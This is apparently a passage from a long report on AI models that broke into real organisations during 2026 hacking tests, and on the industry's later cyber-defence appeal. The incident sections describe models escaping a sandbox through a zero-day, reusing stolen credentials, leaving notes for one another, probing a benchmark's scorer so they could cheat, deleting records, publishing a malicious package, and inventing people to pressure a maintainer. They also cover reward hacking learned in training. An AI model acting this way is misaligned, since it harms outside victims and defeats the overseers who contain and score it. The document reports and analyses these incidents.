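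That helps when maintainers have more reports than they can review, and it would justify giving some trusted testers a model that can write exploits. The case for training a specialized model depends on how much better it sorts reports than a general model with its refusals removed. OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-6 Cyber and a permissive version of Astra the same thousand bug reports, then counting how many serious flaws the maintainers had fixed a month later.

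## Tests that broke into real companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic set up their access schemes to keep criminals from using their models' hacking skills. In 2026, however, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during hacking tests, causing damage without any criminal involvement. These break-ins are the best evidence for the charge that training and testing models on hacking is self-defeating, because developers run such tests partly to protect the public from attacks.

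### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running the exploit benchmark ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and on a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left its safety filters off, as is usual in such tests. The models had no direct connection to the internet.

The models got out through a zero-day in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then entered Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using login details that people had exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test.

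According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and 13 the models ran commands on 41 parts of the live system that processes Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of a group of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

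Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of its AI-based monitoring, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. It had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its data was affected.

On July 19 an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to the ExploitGym run. The next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the material the models had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack on its systems, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21, 13 days after the models first reached the internet.

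OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the models overloaded the internal service, and it went down. OpenAI found that the models had taken control of the service. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The models found another way out the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

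OpenAI at first said the models attacked to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined about 1,300 records of the models' work and found a more complicated motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the models gave for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could trick it. They already had a way to cheat but were worried that the scorer would catch them. About 700 copies of the models took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and the unreleased model for most of the rest.

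Some people suspected a marketing stunt because the story made OpenAI's models sound formidable. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, replied that Hugging Face would have to be part of the conspiracy. METR and Redwood's work makes a stunt even less likely. They took no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI supplied the records and the agreed scope did not cover how extensive the security damage was.

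### The models that refused to help the victim

Hugging Face first gave the more than 17,000 recorded events to leading commercial models to analyse, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of attack commands. In a later account, Hugging Face named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune (2026)). Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

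Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, which also avoids sending stolen credentials to an outside provider. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Willison thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may make them less safe, since attackers can get around them with open-weight models. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security company Corridor, blamed the White House. The US government had made Anthropic suspend Fable in June. Anthropic brought it back with a new safeguard, which the company admitted would reject some harmless requests.

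OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber. That will help in a future attack, but a scheme like this does little for a company that hasn't joined before it is attacked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

The refusals hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack but did not let the attackers in, and by the company's first account its monitoring had already spotted the attack by then. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself, which many victims would lack. Anthropic later found that the Fable 5 filters that had frustrated Hugging Face's defenders would have blocked the three Anthropic break-ins it examined most closely. Removing the filters for everyone would therefore be a poor response. Approving defenders in advance, or within an hour of an emergency, would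 address the problem.

### Anthropic changes its verdict

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three cases among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

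- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Anthropic's later account adds that it deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database.
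- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

Anthropic said in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had believed what they were told. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it had found by then, had stopped on its own.

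Both conclusions looked weaker by September. Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same computer output without the history. The research model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

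Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned, meaning that the models acted against the values it had tried to give them. It blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. I find this more convincing than the July verdict, partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic and partly because it rests on experiments, whereas in July Anthropic had mostly taken the models' written reasoning at face value.

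### The British, Meta and Google cases

AISI discovered a case in its own testing on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

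AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so no model escaped. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior". A genie grants the wish as worded and ignores what the person obviously meant.

Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company. Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a spokesperson blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during an Irregular test, according to Willison (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes a second OpenAI case, in which models mistakenly connected to the internet during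 an Irregular test broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

| Case | Cause | Safeguards in force | Harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Models broke out through a zero-day | Filters off, refusals reduced | Private code, internal data and credentials taken | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the link days later |
| Anthropic, four cases | Internet left open by mistake | Filters off, ordinary safety training kept | Data and credentials taken, records deleted, malicious package run on 15 systems | Anthropic, months after the earliest cases |
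| OpenAI, Irregular test | Internet left open by mistake | Reduced | One website broken into | Irregular |
| AISI | Internet open on purpose | Filters off | Deception of real people; no lasting harm found | AISI's security team |
| Meta | Internet left open by mistake | Not given | One company broken into | Not given |
| Google | An Irregular test; details not given | Not given | Three companies broken into | Not given |

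Irregular was involved in all four Anthropic cases, Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's second one, so a single company's way of setting up tests may explain most of the cases in the table, rather than a pattern across the whole industry. Irregular may not deserve all the blame, though. A source told Axios that the tests had internet access for realism, and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic calls its own cases a misunderstanding between the two companies and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

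The Hugging Face case is the only one in which models got past a barrier built to contain them. Anthropic's models mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, on companies that anyone on the internet could have attacked.

### The test, its conditions or the training

People who say that "testing" caused these break-ins may be blaming the decision to run hacking tests at all, the way the testers ran them, or what the models had learned during training about getting a good score.

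OpenAI would still have had models that broke out of their environments if it had cancelled every hacking test. Its models had started probing their surroundings in May, during training on ordinary tasks. One task involved a spreadsheet and another a protein database, and both depended on files the models couldn't reach. The models looked for workarounds and began leaving notes for one another on the internal service. By the end of the month, some had reached the internet and used strangers' Hugging Face credentials during work unrelated to ExploitGym.

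Hacking tests made the outcome worse because the models were told to attack something, and ExploitGym gave them a reason to choose Hugging Face. But such tests usually end without an incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work, including many from outside hacking tests, and found no further case as serious as the four it had disclosed.

The test conditions strongly affected how the models behaved. Testers have to switch off the filters to measure a model's skill, but they can still prevent accidental internet access, state the rules and make sure the task is possible. None of Anthropic's four prompts said which systems were off limits. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than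 a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. OpenAI could have kept the instructions to stay within bounds, probably without hiding the models' skill at writing exploits.

ExploitGym's hardest tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their notes to one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. AISI also found that a faulty prompt had made its challenge look unsolvable in some runs, although Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed.

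Jingxuan He, who co-wrote ExploitGym, told Bloomberg in an interview carried in The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* that the team had always expected models to cheat and had built in a way to detect it. Earlier models had cheated only inside the test environment. He now wants more secure testing software and, eventually, mathematical guarantees that a model can't break it. In July, the detection had an unintended effect. Some models had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, which gave them a reason to investigate the scorer.

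Outside critics mostly agree with He about the conditions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that such incidents are preventable and suggested that OpenAI could have asked the model to look for holes in its containment before putting it inside. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

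Yet conditions can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same test. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 attempts. Later copies of Mythos 5 reused accounts that an earlier copy had left behind, so its nine cases are not fully independent, but the gap is large. Anthropic saw a similar gap when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a sealed test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

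OpenAI has published direct evidence that training taught its models to cheat. In one training task, a model had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that models cheated this way, and probed systems outside the task, more often over the course of the training that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

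The security blog rud.is partly blames specialist training, saying that leading security companies had sold OpenAI large amounts of material on attack techniques. Such material may have made the models better at breaking into systems. But OpenAI's examples of rewarded misbehaviour involve copying software and changing the time on a social media post, and both were rewarded because the scoring program checked only the result.

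Anthropic's search of its own training was less conclusive. The company found some biased reasoning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. More training on good conduct reduced the problem.

In the Irregular tests, a closed connection would have prevented the harm whatever the models had learned. At OpenAI, the connection was closed, but training had made the models unusually persistent in trying to open it. These cases are evidence that the companies ran their hacking tests badly, not that they should stop running them. The OpenAI case is also evidence of a problem with how the company trained its models, which makes the charge of self-defeat more serious than a test accident would.

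### If nobody had run the tests

Without these tests, Hugging Face and the other victims would not have been broken into. The public might also have known less, depending on what one thinks the tests revealed.

AISI's simulated networks had shown by April that models can hack, without harming any real company, so the break-ins weren't needed to show that. OpenAI says the July incident added proof that the skill carries over to real systems, including ones whose source code the models can't read. That is worth knowing, and Stamos told NPR he was glad the break-ins had happened, as a warning of what hacking would look like six months later. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn partly proved him right. But those attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, so organisations that had acted on AISI's warning in April would have been about as well prepared without the break-ins.

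The break-ins exposed model behavior that OpenAI and Anthropic might otherwise have discovered later, perhaps from a customer. While investigating the July attack, OpenAI found new examples of models being rewarded for cheating. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it now tests for such misalignment. The safeguards on public products would have blocked many of the actions, but a model stolen from a developer would not have had those safeguards.

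The tests are also hard to credit with giving early warning, because nobody was reading the results. Anthropic's first case happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. The two victims it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. Gemini's break-ins took about four months to become public. Anthropic started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI understood what its models had done only after Hugging Face caught them. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been worse, the other cases might still be unread in the developers' files.

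The AI companies could largely have learned the same things safely. Anthropic reproduced Mythos 5's behaviour in a sealed simulation once it knew what to look for. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in the simulation only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated. Those results don't show how the models would treat a real company, and the accidents are some of the only evidence of that.

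### Who is legally responsible

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before anyone knew that it came from another AI company's test. According to rud.is, it is an open question whether "the model did it" protects the people who configured and launched the test, because legislators wrote computer fraud laws with human attackers in mind. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that the access was intentional. OpenAI intended its models to attack the programs in ExploitGym, but there is no evidence that anyone there intended them to attack Hugging Face.

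A civil claim for negligence would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, not on its intent. There is evidence on both sides. OpenAI had cut off direct internet access, and the models needed an unknown flaw to get around that. But its staff had let a suspicious run continue in June, and the company restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that models had taken over an internal service. I think the second set of facts would trouble a court more, because by July 7 OpenAI knew that its models could defeat at least one of its defences.

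Responsibility is harder to assign in the Irregular cases, because a court would have to divide it between the developer that supplied an unrestricted model and the tester that supplied the environment. Victims also can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, so in practice their rights have depended on the developers' willingness to search their own records and tell them.

The European Union took the first official action. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and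 how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests. Some argue that the tests fall under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development that a company carries out before putting a model on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for the market, so the exemption seems to fit it well.

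The exemption is hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The model accounted for only about 5% of the attack, but the Commission could build a case on that. Under the Act, the exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model loose on the internet is certainly in real-world conditions, but the companies could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, not accidents.

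In its code of practice, the EU asks developers to do this kind of testing. If the exemption is read broadly enough to cover all such testing before a model's release, European regulators would be encouraging companies to run risky tests but would have no power under the Act over how safely they run them.

The companies may also have an argument based on timing, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, after the break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still examining the companies' answers. Formal cases could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or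 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

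## The August 2026 appeal for stronger cyber defences and its critics

On August 27, 2026, five weeks after admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published an open letter warning of a surge in AI-enabled cyberattacks. More than 100 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking. Critics saw the letter as marketing, an attempt to shift blame, or proof that the companies did not believe their own warnings.

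### What the signatories asked for

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The signatories say hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet are at risk, but that defenders can use AI to fix weaknesses that have built up for years if they act soon enough.

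The letter has requests for four groups:

- Every organisation should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and set higher standards for the software it buys or builds, including code written by AI.
- Security and technology companies should test defences against the most capable models, share information about attacks, and help essential services install AI tools.
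- Governments should fund the defence of essential services that lack money or staff, coordinate the response to attacks, and speed up the growth of trusted access programmes, the kind of scheme that OpenAI and Anthropic run.
- Leading AI developers should provide "responsible model access", funding, training and practical help, make AI agents traceable, and share threat assessments with governments.

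Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted the appeal's lack of specific commitments, deadlines and investments. The appeal asks AI developers for "significant funding", for example, but gives no amount or date, so nobody can check later whether OpenAI or Google provided it.

Axios also reported a call for AI developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, as Hugging Face had needed in July. The text on OpenAI's website is vaguer and doesn't tie access to incidents. It proposes no binding rule for AI developers and doesn't mention the July break-in, although *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) linked the appeal to models that had escaped their tests.

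The signatories included banks, insurers and card companies as well as technology firms. But most of the security vendors on the list already sold AI security products, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

The security blog flyingpenguin verified 108 of the 116 names it found and counted 87 American companies. It found no hospital, water utility or government among the names. Meta, xAI and Nvidia were also missing.

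The blog promotes a rival tool and reads too much into some missing signatures, since some organisations may not have been asked to sign. It also says that no internet backbone operator signed, but its own table lists Deutsche Telekom and Lumen. Still, its count shows that the letter represents companies that sell defences and some of their customers, but hardly represents the hospitals and waterworks it describes as most exposed.

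### What happened after August

The signatories predicted that attacks would become more widespread and more sophisticated. Evidence since then supports the first prediction much better than the second.

Neither was very daring. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had said that AI would transform attack and defence within months. On August 18 three US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, which run industrial equipment. According to SiliconANGLE, they were using the scripts to look for targets and develop their methods, and the sectors at risk included water utilities.

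Britain's official assessment changed during November. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a real prospect of such a rise. Experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws AI was finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

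The two statements don't necessarily conflict. The new attacks used old weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key, so their number could rise even if attackers exploited few of the newly discovered flaws.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) explains how to defend against "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack, choosing each one based on the last. Security testers built them for authorised work. The NCSC considers Artex the most prominent. According to Martin, attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

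Japan has published the most detailed figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts reports of personal data leaks caused by unauthorised access. The table's daily averages are calculated from the monthly totals.

| Month (2026) | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
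| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily average in early October was five times that of September. In 16 days the commission received about two thirds as many reports as the 1,256 it received in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The leaks since April had affected a cumulative 260 million people. This is about twice Japan's population because the total counts many people more than once. The government promised emergency countermeasures.

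*Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese website Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The commission's figures can't confirm this because they don't record how the attackers worked.

They may also exaggerate the number of separate break-ins. When someone breaks into a contractor that handles a company's data, both the contractor and the company may report it, so a single attack on a contractor with 50 clients could produce dozens of reports. This may matter a good deal for the October figure, as *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), published on Nippon.com in December, describes a rise in this kind of breach.

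On the other hand, the figures leave out finance and telecommunications companies, which report elsewhere. Double reporting alone could explain a fivefold rise only if it had suddenly become far more common. So attacks in Japan probably did rise sharply, but it is unknown how much of the rise was due to AI.

### What the FBI could and could not see

The FBI has better evidence of AI's involvement but gives no figures. In a notice dated December 5, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), it says attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October, with targets including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI writes "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence because of an executive order. The phrase doesn't mean that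 the attackers have a model smarter than any human.

Investigators recognise an AI agent partly by its behaviour. It decides quickly, rapidly changes failed requests, and uses login details as soon as it finds them. Some Artex attacks are easier to recognise because the attacking program includes the word "artex" when it identifies itself to a website.

But attackers can change that text, and the NCSC says current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless attackers and miss quieter ones.

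The attacks the FBI describes are fairly basic. The attackers map an organisation's websites, look for login pages, and try common passwords on many accounts. The danger is that they can combine several small mistakes quickly enough to gain administrator control before anyone reacts. The FBI therefore recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and that staff review these decisions afterwards.

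People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News. AI has mainly made the attackers' work cheaper and faster.

None of these sources shows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, or how far the companies that signed the letter helped cause them. Attackers used cheap open models, which the signatories may have had nothing to do with, and models bought through illegal resellers, which could include the signatories' own. It is fair to blame a company for a specific attack only if someone knows which model the attackers used, and public accounts rarely include that information.

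### Is the warning marketing?

John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, said the letter seemed intended as "self-serving PR". He compared a developer that releases ever more capable models while warning of disaster to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". But he called the letter's technical premise sound. *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026) includes his comments and those of other security executives.

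Chris Hughes of Noma Security similarly pointed out that many signatories sell cloud services, AI models or security products, so they gain when companies spend more on security. Hughes also expected widespread AI-enabled attacks. He and Gallagher were accusing the signatories of profiting from a real danger.

Sam Altman had accused Anthropic of much the same thing in April, with his remark about bomb shelters, four months before his own company published the letter.

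In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox responds by questioning whether Anthropic, in fierce competition with other developers, would forgo the return on a model costing more than $1 billion just to create hype. He adds that others with no reason to promote Anthropic were also worried, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve.

This is a good defence of Anthropic's decision in April, though the company mostly delayed revenue rather than giving it up. By June it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The same argument is a weak defence of the August letter, because the companies gave up nothing by signing it and its recommendations could bring some of them business.

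Another reply is that the incidents were real. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the theory that OpenAI staged the Hugging Face break-in "ridiculous". The author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concedes that OpenAI might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubts the gain would outweigh the harm of looking unable to control them.

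Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, accepts that the break-ins happened but objects to how the AI companies used them. In CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, he accuses the companies of replacing "we screwed up" with the message that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable.

The letter partly supports his complaint. It urges every organisation to respond as urgently as it would to a serious security incident, but leaves out the incidents its authors had caused. Gallagher similarly suspected that the companies wanted to shift liability to the organisations about to be attacked.

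Still, the advice to those organisations was sound. The NCSC, which doesn't sell AI models, later said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Repeating that advice wasn't deceptive, but the companies should also have explained what they had done wrong.

### Who should choose the remedy?

A company that understands a danger may be the wrong one to decide how to deal with it. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, told CPO Magazine that the letter amounted to "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". He wanted the signatories to contribute substantial money of their own, and governments to pay for basic protections, such as backups and taking industrial controllers off the public internet, before buying AI tools to add to insecure systems.

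John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies that earn billions from the security industry don't give free services to towns that can't afford to pay. He said some already do. Anthropic and OpenAI also fund some open-source security work. But Strand's proposal would give a small town help whether or not the government agreed to pay.

The request to expand trusted access programmes creates a clearer conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic decide who can join their programmes, so more defenders would depend on the two companies if governments promoted them. The blog Flyingpenguin prefers software that lets a water utility choose its own model and keep its own logs, but like the signatories, it is recommending something it promotes itself.

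Nvidia proposed another remedy in July, when it launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools after AI models' refusals had hindered Hugging Face. Platformer regards the alliance mainly as lobbying against limits on open models. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI, so it too benefits from the solution it favours. But a commercial interest can't be enough reason to reject a remedy, because that standard would rule out nearly all of them.

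JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen wants independent oversight and binding rules that companies can't write for themselves. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Branch says a threat serious enough to need urgent government action is serious enough to need both. Branch accuses the companies of spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block such rules.

This charge is more serious than the one about selling fire extinguishers. A company may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, and the statement doesn't specify which signatory opposed which rule. But the accusation of hypocrisy is fair if a signatory asks for public money because of a danger while fighting every serious limit on its own contribution to that danger.

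In Alger's article, Dana Simberkoff, the chief risk officer at the software company AvePoint, suggested practical rules for companies that test powerful models near real systems. Outsiders would review the plan beforehand, and a separate team would monitor the test. The company would have to report incidents, and outside victims would not be left to bear the loss. These rules would have applied directly to the break-ins of 2026, but the letter includes none of them.

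### Schneier's case for giving up on control

The security expert Bruce Schneier has less faith in rules. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published weeks before the letter, he argues that all attempts to control AI hacking are futile, including limited access, export controls, blocked requests, compulsory kill switches and pauses in research. Most of these measures apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. He thinks US companies are at most a few months ahead.

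He also argues that controls harm defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. If newer models keep finding flaws in software that older models wrote, defenders will need the newest models. Since he sees no prospect of global regulation, he wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills.

Schneier and the signatories both want to give capable AI to defenders, but he considers the companies' gatekeeping part of the problem. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, likewise told Alger that defenders should plan for attackers with extremely capable AI, because withholding that capability from attackers is unlikely to work for long.

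Artex shows how hard control can be, since removing the original didn't stop the tool from spreading. According to ThreatRoundup, the original disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search of internet records from June 1 to November 24 found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

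However, Schneier understated the value of the leading models' advantage. He wrote that the company Aisle had reproduced Mythos's results with a smaller model, but Aisle's small models had only recognised flaws that Anthropic had already found. He also treated the open-weight Kimi K3 as a rival to the leading US models, though it was far behind them at writing exploits.

Even if control eventually fails, a few months' lead can also be useful if defenders use it. Mozilla has already fixed Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview, so an attacker who later gets an equally capable model can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update. Schneier is more convincing about what happens when defenders don't use the delay, since the organisations in most danger in autumn 2026 had left old weaknesses open.

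### Would a company that believed its warnings stop?

Gallagher said it was easy to be cynical about a company that issues urgent warnings while releasing more powerful models. A stronger version of his criticism is that anyone who really expected disaster would stop building these models.

OpenAI partly accepts this reasoning in its safety policy. Platformer reports that the policy committed OpenAI to halting further development of a model at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The short delay to Astra was consistent with that commitment, but OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

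Anthropic went further in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

- Anthropic delayed the first large stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend).
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it had better filters against misuse.
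- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make AI more capable.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. So the company slowed down but did not stop.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The forecast does not cover the other two measures.

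Anthropic's defenders can use this estimate to argue that one company achieves little by stopping alone, because others carry on. If so, a company can believe its warnings and still keep working, especially if it expects to be more careful than whoever would replace it. Critics can answer that a delay of two or three days lets a company look responsible while giving up very little.

The release pause may be a better test of sincerity, because Anthropic can't earn money from new models it doesn't release. It also bears more directly on cyberattacks, since it should keep ordinary customers from misusing those models before the filters are ready. But it does nothing about the cheap open models that attackers used in the autumn. Anthropic also gives up more the longer the pause lasts, and Amodei tied its end to better filters rather than a date.

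The argument that a sincere company would stop holds only if stopping would greatly reduce the danger. If it wouldn't, carrying on doesn't show that the company is lying. That reply is convenient for developers, though, and if they all use it, nobody stops. It also gives no reason to oppose a rule requiring them all to slow down together. A company's position on such rules is therefore better evidence of what it believes than its refusal to stop while others continue.

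### Using the warnings in court

On November 12, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

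Warnings help the plaintiffs because they make it hard for a company to say it didn't know of a danger, but they don't prove that the business practice is unlawful. The suit also cites warnings that AI threatens humanity, a far larger danger than the one in the August letter. A rise in password attacks on Japanese companies does not show that this larger danger exists.

A court order would address the companies' argument against stopping alone better than a voluntary pause, because it could bind five leading developers at once. But it would not cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose models anyone can download.

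The case could also discourage frank warnings, because if courts treat them as evidence against the companies that make them, lawyers will advise those companies to say less. The public would then learn about dangerous models later, perhaps from their victims. Requiring developers to report test results and accidents would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.

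### Sincere, self-serving and true

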